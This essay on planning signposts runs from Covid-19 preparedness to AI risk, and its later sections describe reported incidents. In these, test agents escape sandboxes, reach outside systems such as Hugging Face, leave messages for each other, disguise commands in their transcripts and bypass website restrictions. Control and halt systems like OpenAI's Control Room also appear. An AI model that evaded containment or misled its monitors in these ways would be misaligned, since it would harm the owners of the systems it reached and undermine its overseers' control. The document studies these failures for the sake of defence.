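| Severity resembles a known influenza | None that was clear. On 23 January there were 17 deaths among 557 reported cases (3%) | No change: on 28 January advisers based the worst case on pandemic influenza | None |

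The severity assumption was mostly right. Reported cases leave out many mild infections, so 3% was probably too high, but it was close to the 2.5% in the UK's influenza scenario. The assumption about illness came as much from SARS as from influenza, since infections without symptoms had been widespread in past influenza pandemics. Even so, UK officials had based much of their influenza advice on asking sick people to stay at home.

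UK advisers could change templates quickly. On 13 January NERVTAG, which advises the health department on new respiratory viruses, noted that influenza guidance was "not directly relevant", because influenza spreads efficiently and has a short incubation period. Its members expected something closer to SARS or MERS. On 28 January the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises ministers, urged caution about comparisons with SARS and MERS and recommended adapting the influenza guidance instead. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, describes both meetings in a witness statement released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023).

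That change took 15 days and was partly right. The virus did spread more like influenza than like SARS, but its incubation period was about five days, roughly twice influenza's. Vallance says that SAGE used influenza only where it helped and later compared the two diseases feature by feature, but the evidence against SARS as a template did not show that influenza would fit.

Parts of the SARS template also stayed in force. Officials had classed the new disease as a high consequence infectious disease, and *Chapter 1* of the UK government's technical report on the pandemic notes that this at first made samples difficult to move.

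### The German report and the Diamond Princess

*Transmission of 2019-nCoV Infection from an Asymptomatic Contact in Germany* (Rothe, Schunk and colleagues, 30 January 2020) described four infected employees of a company near Munich. A colleague from Shanghai had attended meetings there on 20 and 21 January. According to the letter, she felt well throughout her visit and fell ill on the flight home. One of the four, a man who had met her, developed symptoms on 24 January. By 28 January the other three had tested positive, two of whom had never met her.

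According to the blog Science Surf, doctors had described an infected ten-year-old without symptoms a week before the German letter. But that case showed only that a person could carry the virus without feeling ill, while the letter was about whether such a person could pass it on.

The German researchers had not spoken to the visitor before they published, and had relied on what the four patients told them. On 3 February the journal *Science* reported that she did have symptoms in Germany, according to the University of Washington's *Study claiming new coronavirus can be transmitted by people without symptoms* (2020). Germany's public health agency, the Robert Koch Institute, thought that she might have had mild, unspecific symptoms. DW's *Germany* (2020) reports that Sweden's public health agency accused the researchers of "major flaws and errors", but that the Robert Koch Institute said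 nobody could yet rule out spread without symptoms.

The same cluster contained better evidence, which did not depend on how the visitor had felt. *Evidence Supporting Transmission of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2* (Furukawa, Brooks and Sobel, 2020) points out that the German man had exposed two colleagues before he fell ill. Neither had any other known contact with an infected person, and the virus was not yet spreading in Germany. The dispute over the visitor drew attention away from these two infections.

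German officials acted on this evidence. They traced 16 further infections to the visitor and concluded that people could spread the virus before they had symptoms. From the first German cases, they recommended tracing everyone a patient had met since two days before the patient's symptoms began, as *Field investigations of SARS-CoV-2-outbreaks in Germany by the Robert Koch Institute* recounts.

UK advisers had noticed the possibility even earlier. SAGE's minutes of 28 January record that the evidence was limited but that some spread without symptoms seemed to be occurring. However, a paper prepared for Public Health England that month described the data as "not adequate to provide evidence for major asymptomatic/subclinical transmission", according to The Independent's *Coronavirus*. That was a fair summary, but nobody had adequate evidence that such spread was minor either.

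On 5 March, Japan's health ministry announced that 410 of the 696 people infected on the Diamond Princess, a cruise ship with an outbreak on board, had no symptoms (59%). A study of 262 patients in Beijing had found only 13 without symptoms (5%). *Transmission and clinical characteristics of asymptomatic patients with SARS-CoV-2 infection*, a review, reports both figures. The gap probably reflects who got tested. Hospitals mostly see people who feel ill, while health workers on the ship also tested people who felt well.

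Some of the 410 may have fallen ill later. Health workers in Nanjing found 24 infected contacts without symptoms, and five of them later developed symptoms. If the same share fell ill on the ship, about 325 people, or 47% of those infected, never had symptoms. The count also didn't measure how many others these people had infected. But it was strong evidence that a health service testing only the sick would miss a large part of the epidemic.

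A testing rule based on a template can hide the evidence against that template. In 2003, doctors in Toronto initially missed the SARS patient who set off the city's first hospital outbreak, because the patient had not travelled. Tam recalls that the patient had caught the disease from someone who had travelled. American officials repeated the mistake in February 2020, when they restricted tests mostly to people with a link to China or to a confirmed case.

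### What the UK's triggers measured

On 22 January, SAGE agreed that the government should review its response if the virus spread from person to person outside China, or if the UK had a severe case. Six days later it reaffirmed both triggers and considered adding a third, several mild cases in different parts of the UK. These events would show that the virus was getting closer, but not whether the government's plan would work against it.

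Testing capacity would have made a better signpost for containment. In late January SAGE expected laboratories to manage 400 to 500 tests a day. If each confirmed case led to 20 tests of contacts, laboratories would reach their limit at about 25 new cases a day. If cases doubled every four days, there would be 100 a day eight days later. Officials could have done this calculation in January and agreed to reconsider containment at ten new cases a day, about five days before laboratories reached their limit.

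The BBC, reporting the Inquiry's findings, said containment had failed by 12 March, but scientists had not advised a change because they did not know how widely the virus was spreading. Sir Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, also "did not wish the UK to be the first country to abandon containment". A threshold agreed in January would have given him a reason to act before other countries did. The threshold would also have had to account for untested infections, since confirmed cases were bound to lag behind the epidemic.

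### Assumption-based planning

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes RAND's method for choosing signposts. RAND, an American research organisation, had developed it for the US Army, which had been planning up to 30 years ahead by extending current trends. Extending trends works poorly when the future is very uncertain. The new method starts from an existing plan and has five steps.

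1. List the plan's important assumptions. An assumption is important if planners would have to change the plan significantly were it false.
2. Find the vulnerable ones, which some plausible event could break within the period the plan covers.
3. Define signposts, meaning events or thresholds that clearly indicate a change in an assumption's vulnerability.
4. Choose shaping actions, which help an assumption to hold, or to fail if its failure would be welcome.
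5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

In an influenza plan, the assumption that nobody can stop the spread is important because without it planners would need mass testing and quarantine. The assumption was vulnerable because health authorities had already stopped SARS. A suitable signpost that it had failed would be a country reversing a large epidemic without a vaccine, as China did in February 2020. Planners could hedge by working out beforehand how quickly laboratories could expand.

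Planners find it hard to imagine events that break with current trends. The RAND team therefore asked 16 experts to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep and having to guess what the Army now did. Each could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world. Their questions, such as whether the United Nations could now enforce sanctions militarily, showed which changes they thought could upset the Army's plans. Dewar and colleagues advise against discarding unlikely changes too early. During the Cold War, few American planners would have picked the disappearance of the Soviet threat as the most likely reason for troops to leave Europe.

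A signpost should also be hard to misread or fake. A single United Nations intervention does not show that the UN has replaced the United States as the world's policeman, so planners have to decide how many interventions would persuade them and which events would count against the idea. Technology is often easier to watch, because engineers usually demonstrate a new weapon years before an army can use it.

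The main success story comes from Peter Schwartz, a former planner at Royal Dutch/Shell. Shell was considering an expensive platform for a gas field off Norway. The investment relied on high gas prices, which depended partly on an informal European limit of 35% on the Soviet share of the market. Shell's planners reasoned that political reform in the Soviet Union could end the limit. They identified people who might lead such reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985, Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser.

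This is one success, told afterwards by someone from the company, and Schwartz gives few details of what Shell did next. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing can prove in the short term that a planning method works. They considered their own method a success because Army planners found it useful, which is a much easier test to pass than whether the plans turned out better.

In a later book with the same title, Dewar focuses on vulnerable assumptions that are also "load-bearing", without which the plan would collapse. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a summary of the book, adds that unwelcome surprises often come from assumptions that leaders had forgotten they were making.

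### Assumption checks, red teams and expiry dates

Intelligence analysts use a shorter procedure called a key assumptions check. They write down a judgement, list everything that must be true for it to hold, and ask why they believe each item and what could make it false. They then separate the solid assumptions from those that need a caveat or have little support. Neustadt and May's column for what officials presume has much the same purpose.

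The check might have helped in the search for the Washington snipers in October 2002. Police were looking for a white van, but the two killers drove a blue saloon car, and officers had checked its number plate several times during the attacks. If somebody had asked why the vehicle had to be a white van, the answer would have been that witnesses had seen one near a shooting, which was weak evidence because white vans are common. But because we already know how the search ended, cases like this cannot show how often the check changes analysts' minds in time, or how often it makes them drop a correct assumption.

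Hallett (2025) explains in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* that SAGE gives ministers a single consensus view during a crisis. A consensus is easier to act on than an argument, but it can hide that, say, a fifth of the advisers doubt the plan's main assumption. Hallett concluded that groupthink often undermined the advice UK ministers received. She recommended regular use of red teams, which are groups whose job is to attack a plan, and said they should come from outside government.

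The UK's experience suggests that criticism alone achieves little. Sir Mark Walport's warnings about prevention and ministers' ideas in 2017 had little effect, and nobody had to explain why. A red team would be more useful if the plan's owners had to answer its criticisms in writing and say what evidence would change their minds.

Vallance has proposed that strategies carry an expiry date, after which officials would have to review or replace them. The UK's only pandemic strategy was more than eight years old when Covid-19 arrived. But officials can renew a plan without questioning it, as New Zealand's health ministry did with its influenza plan in 2017.

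An expiry date would probably help most when a strategy seems to be succeeding, because then no alarming event prompts a review. New Zealand's elimination strategy seemed to be succeeding in June 2021. If it had been due to expire that autumn, somebody would already have been working on a replacement when the Delta outbreak began in August.

### When to switch

Once a signpost appears, officials still have to decide whether to give up the template. Suppose that a needless switch costs C and that staying with a wrong template costs L, both compared with having chosen correctly. If p is the probability that the template is wrong, switching has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and staying has an expected cost of pL. Switching is better when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

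p > C / (C + L)

If L is four times C, the threshold is C / 5C, or 20%. Officials should switch once they reach it, even though they still think the old template is probably right.

New evidence changes p, the probability that the template is wrong. Suppose officials start with p at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and then observe something four times as likely if the template is wrong as if it is right. The odds become 4 to 9, so p rises to 4/13, or about 31%, which is past the 20% threshold. An observation 2.25 times as likely would have been enough to reach the threshold, because it would have raised the odds to 2.25 to 9, or 1 to 4.

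C and L depend on the action as well as the template. Tracing contacts from two days before a patient fell ill takes a few extra telephone calls for each case. If missing those contacts is 19 times as bad as making the calls, the threshold is only 5%, so German officials did not need to settle the dispute over the Munich letter before they changed their advice. A national lockdown has a far higher C and needs stronger evidence. UK advisers asked for adequate evidence of major transmission, a standard that suits a scientific conclusion but is too strict for a precaution that takes little effort.

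The formula also assumes that officials have to decide at once. Suppose a week of testing would settle the question, but the delay would add a loss of D if the template proved wrong. Waiting then has an expected loss of pD. With p at 31%, waiting beats an immediate switch if D is less than 2.25C, or 56% of L. Waiting for a quick, decisive test, such as testing the healthy contacts of known patients, is therefore often right. Waiting for more reports to accumulate is much harder to justify, because infections that double every four days more than triple in a week.

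### False alarms and repeated evidence

A threshold of 20% produces many false alarms. Imagine 100 outbreaks in which the template is wrong ten times. A signpost appears in 80% of the outbreaks where the template is wrong and 20% of those where it is right. Officials will see it 26 times, and 18 of those will be false alarms. With L still four times C, three policies have these total costs:

| Policy | Needless switches | Wrong templates kept | Total cost |
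|---|---|---|---|
| Never switch | 0 | 10 | 40C |
| Always switch | 90 | 0 | 90C |
| Switch when the signpost appears | 18 | 2 | 26C |

Following the signpost is the cheapest policy, although 69% of the switches are unnecessary. Politicians may find this record hard to defend, and after a few false alarms they may start to ignore the signpost. They will then bear the cost of using the wrong templates on top of the cost of the unnecessary switches.

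Officials can limit the harm from false alarms by starting with steps they can reverse, such as manufacturing a vaccine before deciding whether to inject it. They also need to know when and how to reverse them. *De-escalation strategies for non-pharmaceutical interventions following infectious disease outbreaks* (El Bcheraoui, Müller and colleagues, 2021) reports that national pandemic plans often contain thresholds for stepping up a response but are less clear about stepping down. Only 39 of the 1,762 documents it identified gave criteria for easing restrictions, and it found almost no evidence about what happened afterwards.

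Watching more signposts also produces more false alarms. If planners watch ten independent signposts, each with a 20% chance of appearing while the template is sound, the chance that at least one appears is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). They should therefore decide in advance how much weight to give each signpost instead of switching templates whenever one appears.

Another mistake is to count the same evidence more than once. Three independent observations, each four times as likely if the template is wrong, would raise the probability that it is wrong from 10% to 88%. Three newspaper articles about the Munich cluster count as only one observation, so they would raise it to 31%. Scientific studies can also share a weakness. Nine of the reports that Furukawa and colleagues reviewed came from China, where patients might have caught the virus from someone who was never tested. A tenth Chinese report would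 have added little. Singapore's seven clusters were more informative because there was less undetected spread there.

Officials can also discard too much evidence when part of it turns out to be wrong. Suppose that, after the correction, the visitor's case was only 1.5 times as likely if people spread the virus before symptoms as if they didn't. That case alone would raise a 10% probability of spread before symptoms to 14%, below the threshold. But if the two infections among the German colleagues were together four times as likely, and officials treated them as separate evidence, the probability would be 40% (odds of 6 to 9). These numbers are only illustrative, but writing them down would have made people ask which part of the letter the criticism affected.

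### Signposts for AI plans

The same method can be used on plans for AI. The next table lists six assumptions that developers or governments rely on and a possible signpost for each.

| Planning assumption | Signpost | Who would see it | Has it appeared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent under test cannot reach outside systems | An outside connection from a test that should be offline | The developer's security staff, or the owner of the system it reaches | Yes, at Anthropic in January 2026 and at OpenAI in May |
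| Agents under test work alone | One agent uses a message or file that another left for it | Staff who run the shared software | Yes, at OpenAI in May 2026 |
| An agent's written reasoning shows what it will do | Researchers change the evidence it sees, and its reasoning changes but its actions do not | Researchers with access to the model and its transcripts | Largely, in tests Anthropic reported in September 2026 |
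| Tests of one agent show how a team will behave | A team does clearly worse than one agent on the same safety task | Anyone who can use the model | Yes, in the 2026 experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues |
| Developers have time to prepare safeguards before the next large advance | AI progress reaches twice the rate expected without AI's help | The developer, and outsiders to whom it gives data | Disputed: Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based partly on expected progress |
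| Controls on chips keep dangerous abilities in few hands | A freely available model matches an ability that leading developers restrict | Anyone | Partly: the best free models are only months behind |

After a sandbox leaks, a developer can keep using sandboxes but must stop treating them as sufficient, for example by also limiting what an agent could do if it got out. The switching rule is useful here because many of the precautions cause little disruption. On 27 June, pausing OpenAI's evaluation would have delayed a set of test results. If an attack on another company is 19 times as bad as such a delay, a 5% chance that the safeguards were failing would have justified a pause. By that date, staff had direct evidence that agents were not working alone.

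Planners also need to count separate warnings carefully. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but nearly all were copies of one model, so their behaviour provides far fewer independent observations. Anthropic's four incidents were also related, because the same outside company built the exercises. OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents are more informative together, because they involved different models and test environments.

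### Evidence inside the companies

Outsiders can check only two of the six signposts without a developer's help: how teams of agents behave and what free models can do. Epidemiologists had a milder version of this problem in January 2020. Vallance recalls that Chinese scientists shared the virus's genome but much less clinical data, and that some passed on information at considerable personal risk. Once the virus had left China, doctors in Germany and Singapore could study it themselves, whereas outsiders cannot study an AI model that its developer has not released.

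Companies also have reason to wait longer than everyone else would like, even if they are honest and have the same evidence as their critics. Suppose again that L is four times C, but that the company would bear only a quarter of L because most of the harm would fall on other people. Its own loss equals C, so its threshold for switching is 50% instead of 20%. At a 31% probability that its plan is failing, society would want it to switch and the company would rather continue. If a delay also lets a competitor overtake it, doubling its loss from a needless switch, its threshold rises to 67%.

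Laws in California and the European Union require developers to report serious incidents, but a useful signpost appears before anyone suffers serious harm. The notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another in May, for example, would probably not have counted as a serious incident. A rule that covered signposts would have to name them in advance. Otherwise, staff would have to guess which oddities mattered, and managers could dismiss an awkward one afterwards.

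Compulsory reporting would also make a company's silence more informative. Suppose outsiders think there is a 30% chance that an assumption has failed, and that the company would notice a failure 80% of the time. If the company publishes only half of what it notices, its silence lowers the probability to about 20% (0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7)). If it has to publish everything it notices, its silence lowers the probability to about 8% (0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7)).

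Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, since details of how they speed up research could help competitors do the same. A developer could keep those details private but publish its list of signposts and state whether each had appeared, while an independent auditor checked the underlying records. METR has done similar work at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the companies controlled its access, and its investigators reached OpenAI only after the attack. An auditor there in May could have asked why agents were leaving files for each other.

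Dewar and colleagues worried that a military opponent might fake a signpost. AI agents may also produce misleading evidence, as some of OpenAI's did when they disguised commands in their transcripts. Auditors should therefore prefer records that the agents cannot edit, such as network logs kept on separate machines.

The owners of other systems keep such records too. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did but could not tell OpenAI, because it did not know whose agents were responsible. If developers had to mark their agents' network traffic so that outsiders could recognise it, a company that noticed an intruder would know which developer to contact.

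## Planning by capability instead of by scenario

A signpost can show officials that a template has failed, but they still need something to do next. When UK ministers dropped the influenza strategy in March 2020, they had nothing to replace it with. One way to avoid this is capability planning, in which planners prepare functions useful in many emergencies, such as testing or shutdown, instead of a script for one scenario. They still use scenarios, mainly to work out how large and how fast each function has to be.

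South Korea's test sequences for diseases of unknown cause were an early example of planning by capability. Sir Patrick Vallance argued for such capabilities at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, and all four UK governments have since adopted the idea.

### The UK's strategy of March 2026

The UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) replaced the 2011 influenza strategy. In the UK government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026), the four nations agree to hold flexible plans and a broad range of capabilities (equipment, skilled people and infrastructure). Officials organised the work around five ways an infection can spread instead of around a disease. The routes are respiratory, oral, through blood or sex, by touch, and through living carriers such as mosquitoes.

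The route determines which measures can work. Health workers might control mosquitoes to stop one disease and look for contaminated water to stop another, and masks would help with neither.

For England, the UK government (2026) set 15 outcomes to work towards by 2030. Several would fill gaps that Covid-19 exposed. These include contact tracing that can expand, testing that can reach the whole population, and laws that allow a rapid response. The UK's four governments accept that acting early will sometimes mean a large response to an outbreak that never becomes a pandemic.

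However, the old template has not disappeared. Officials have changed what they plan to build much more than the scenario they use to decide its size. In the current reasonable worst-case scenario, half the population falls ill, 1.34 million people need hospital care and 840,000 die. Those totals fit the rates that officials used for influenza in 2019. In a population of 67.2 million, 33.6 million people would fall ill, of whom 4% would need hospital care and 2.5% would die.

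### Exercise Pegasus

The government tested parts of the new approach in Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic simulation in UK history. The main exercise days were 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025, according to the UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025), a ministerial statement. Participants faced a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The organisers chose a scenario unlike earlier pandemics so that participants would not just rehearse the last one.

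The three days of Pegasus covered emergence, containment and mitigation, so participants had to make decisions about containment, unlike those in Exercise Cygnus and the American exercise Crimson Contagion. The government planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for 2026.

The exercise was a weaker test of whether the country could carry those decisions out. Marsh told the board of NHS England in *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* that one objective was to examine the processes for scaling up capabilities. Organisers asked all 38 local resilience forums, which coordinate local emergency planning, to complete a workbook, and did not expect regional NHS teams to ask hospitals for anything more. A workbook can reveal that nobody knows who should order more tests, but it cannot measure how many tests a laboratory would complete.

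The government scheduled its full report for winter 2026. One early finding is that decision-making roles need to be clearer, particularly for local organisations. Participants in Crimson Contagion ran into similar confusion in 2019, in another country and with another virus. Clear authority is therefore one thing planners can improve without knowing which disease is coming.

### Objections to general plans

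A general plan can be too vague to act on. Hallett made this complaint about the UK government's 2022 Resilience Framework, which covers emergencies of every kind, and it could also be made about the new pandemic strategy. The government states that the strategy is not a plan for responding to a pandemic and does not set out roles and responsibilities for a response. One of its outcomes is a rapid increase in testing, "with ability to reach population level if required". This wording gives no number of tests or deadline, so nobody could tell from it alone whether laboratories were ready.

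Officials can reply that the details belong in other documents. The health department has drafted a response plan for respiratory diseases and intends to adapt it for the other four routes. Departments will also estimate the cost of their plans in advance, and in 2025 the Cabinet Office defined roles within central government. But the Cabinet Office's document is an internal one for national planners, and local organisations most needed clarity.

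In early 2020, South Korean institutions started using a test for a new virus 10 days after officials invited manufacturers to make one. That suggests a better standard for planners, who could set a similar target for the next new virus and run an exercise to see whether laboratories would meet it.

Preparing many functions also takes more work than preparing one, and before Covid-19 the UK did not finish preparing for its single influenza scenario. Sharing functions between plans reduces the work. Suppose a response to each of the five routes needs ten functions, seven common to all the routes and three specific to that route. Separate plans would need 50 functions in total, while plans that shared the common ones would need 22 (7 + 5 × 3).

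The government has committed about £1 billion to health protection for its current spending period. If a pandemic as costly as Covid-19 has a 1% chance of occurring each year, the expected cost over four years is about £15 billion, so the £1 billion would pay for itself if it reduced that cost by 7%. The disadvantage of sharing functions between plans is that the failure of one function affects every plan that relies on it.

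A list of transmission routes is also a template. Planners who use it may assume that diseases with the same route need the same response. SARS and Covid-19, for example, are both respiratory diseases but needed different responses. A respiratory plan has to allow for differences in when people become infectious, how fast the disease spreads and how many people it kills.

The list is still an improvement on choosing between influenza and SARS, because it groups diseases by how they spread, and the response depends on that. A hospital that knows how a virus spreads can choose its first precautions before anyone has identified the virus. The risk is that planners will prepare thoroughly for respiratory diseases and never finish the other plans. They started with the respiratory plan, and it was the one they tested in Pegasus.

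### Functions for very different AI failures

People who plan for AI failures have no agreed equivalent of the five routes, but they can still ask what responders would need across emergencies that otherwise have little in common. The table applies six functions to three imagined failures.

| Function | An agent escapes from a test | Criminals misuse a public model | Many hospitals rely on a faulty model |
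|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the system quickly | Prevents further damage | Works if the developer runs the model, but not if the criminals have downloaded it | Prevents further errors, but removes a tool that staff need |
| Isolating it | Limits which systems it can reach | Helps little, since the criminals control what it connects to | Keeps it from acting without a doctor's approval |
| Reporting incidents | Warns the owners of other systems | Warns other developers about the method | Warns other hospitals |
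| Preserving records | Shows what the agent did | Helps investigators find the criminals | Shows which patients to call back |
| Reaching decision-makers | Gets permission to halt the test | Brings in the police and the developer | Gets permission to withdraw the model |
| Running services without it | Rarely needed | Needed if the developer withdraws the model from everyone | Essential |

Reports and records help in all three cases, though mostly after the harm has begun. Stopping the system is the obvious response to an escaped agent, but it could be dangerous in a hospital that has no other way to do the work. A planner therefore has to make sure that each of the six functions suits the place where people will use it.

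### OpenAI's halt system

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, shows how one developer has built several of these functions. OpenAI tightened its rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It now trains its models to behave as intended, isolates them, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors the models. If one of these protections fails, another should prevent the harm, reduce it or alert somebody.

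OpenAI relies on different protections as a model moves from research to employee use and then public use, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, the company depends mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think training alone can prevent harm yet. Employees then use the model with access to the internet, internal messages and source code, where isolation offers much less protection. The model must pass a safety review before each move.

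OpenAI built a system called Control Room to stop models during research. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of other models. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time that job requests model output, the servers see that it no longer has permission and refuse. OpenAI's *Control Room* puts the time from decision to halt at no more than 35 seconds. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) attributes the delay to a temporary store of permissions, which OpenAI is trying to speed up.

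OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on one mathematics problem. If each took an action every five seconds, they would take 70,000 actions in the 35 seconds before the halt. But people may take much longer to decide on a halt than the servers take to carry it out.

In September the delay was far longer. On the 20th, an agent in training sent a question to an outside chatbot through a gap in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it manually, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had described a rule for pausing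 a run if nobody cleared an alert within 30 minutes. A reliable automatic shutdown would have solved only part of the problem, since a person had known about the alert for most of the delay.

### The September pause

OpenAI responded by pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The company says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, but Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision came hours after disclosures on 25 September. This discrepancy of up to five days matters for judging how quickly the company acted.

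During the pause, OpenAI investigated the gap and blocked it in two independent layers. It decided not to continue training the model involved and planned a fresh run. By the time it announced in October that training had resumed, it had also barred internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in August, after the attack on Hugging Face. Both times it could stop before it fully understood the failure, which is the main advantage of a general function. But both failures involved agents reaching external systems, and both pauses mainly affected the company's own research. The pauses are weak evidence about what would happen if OpenAI had to withdraw a model that hospitals or banks were using.

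The way Control Room handles failure also suits research. If the system breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the servers refuse every request from the research jobs it covers. If the alarm is false, OpenAI loses some results. If a hospital's AI system shut down in the same way, patients might go without care, so the hospital would need another way to do the work before adopting such a rule. OpenAI has separate arrangements for its public services.

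OpenAI lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. The company investigates failed safeguards even if they caused no harm. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that the company was introducing a new internal process for raising safety issues. That month, Australian authorities learned that an OpenAI agent had bypassed restrictions on a Medicare statistics website in June. An internal process does little to help the owner of an affected website unless the company also has a deadline for telling outsiders.

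Records are useful before an emergency as well as after one. OpenAI replays past sessions of Codex, its programming assistant, to see how a new model tends to behave before employees use it for real work.

The company may also make it easier for staff to stop a run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is scored on the results. Ideally, the documents would form a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the risk. Under such a rule, managers would have needed evidence that it was safe to continue the suspicious evaluation in June. OpenAI admits that these arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities keep emerging.

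These functions take a lot of resources. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as generating the model output it checks. A competitor that skipped monitoring could use that power for more training, so a voluntary plan may weaken as competition grows.

### Plans that reach beyond one company

Satya Nadella's advice to companies overlaps heavily with OpenAI's plan, while the resilience measures that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend can help even when a developer is slow to act. Klyman and Piliero propose that governments warn each other, which would extend incident reporting across borders.

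These proposals mostly complement each other. A responder in an emergency also has to know whom to call, and in July Hugging Face did not. A shared list of emergency contacts at developers, large computing companies and government agencies would be cheap, but somebody would have to call the numbers regularly, including at night, to check whether the people who answered could halt a model.

Developers cannot provide the sixth function, because only the organisations that use AI can prepare to work without it. The UK's pandemic strategy is more helpful here than most AI plans, because it requires departments to plan for maintaining services when many staff are absent. If an AI system does a fifth of an office's work, losing it is a little like losing a fifth of the staff. Colleagues can usually cover for an absent employee, but after a few years nobody in the office may remember how to do the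 AI system's work. Managers could check whether staff still know how by switching the system off for a day.

### Slow harms and failures nobody notices

All six functions depend on somebody noticing a failure and recognising it as an emergency, which may never happen if the harm grows slowly. Suppose a hospital investigates whenever diagnostic errors rise by more than 10% in a month. If a faulty AI tool makes errors rise by 2% a month, nobody investigates, although errors double in three years (1.02³⁶ ≈ 2.04). The hospital would detect the problem after five months (1.02⁵ ≈ 1.10) if it compared each month with the last month before it adopted the tool, but it can do this only if it kept the earlier figures.

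Some slow harms involve no errors. People may lose skills, or come to depend on a few companies for work they once did themselves. There is no single system to stop, and a sudden shutdown could do more damage than the dependence. Governments would have to address these harms through ordinary policy, over years.

A fast halt is also useless against a failure that nobody has discovered. Anthropic did not notice the first of its four break-ins for months, and Epic's own tests did not reveal how often its sepsis tool missed cases. Finding such failures requires regular checks against real outcomes when nothing seems wrong, and a plan that funds only emergency functions will not include those checks.

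Stopping a model does not undo what it has already done. Halting Claude Mythos 5 would not have removed its malicious package from the systems that had installed it. If criminals have downloaded a model, there may be no central system to shut down. Potential victims then have to rely on their own preparations, such as patched software and backups. If the criminals used the model to make a biological weapon, the most useful preparations would include the laboratories and contact tracers in the UK's pandemic strategy.
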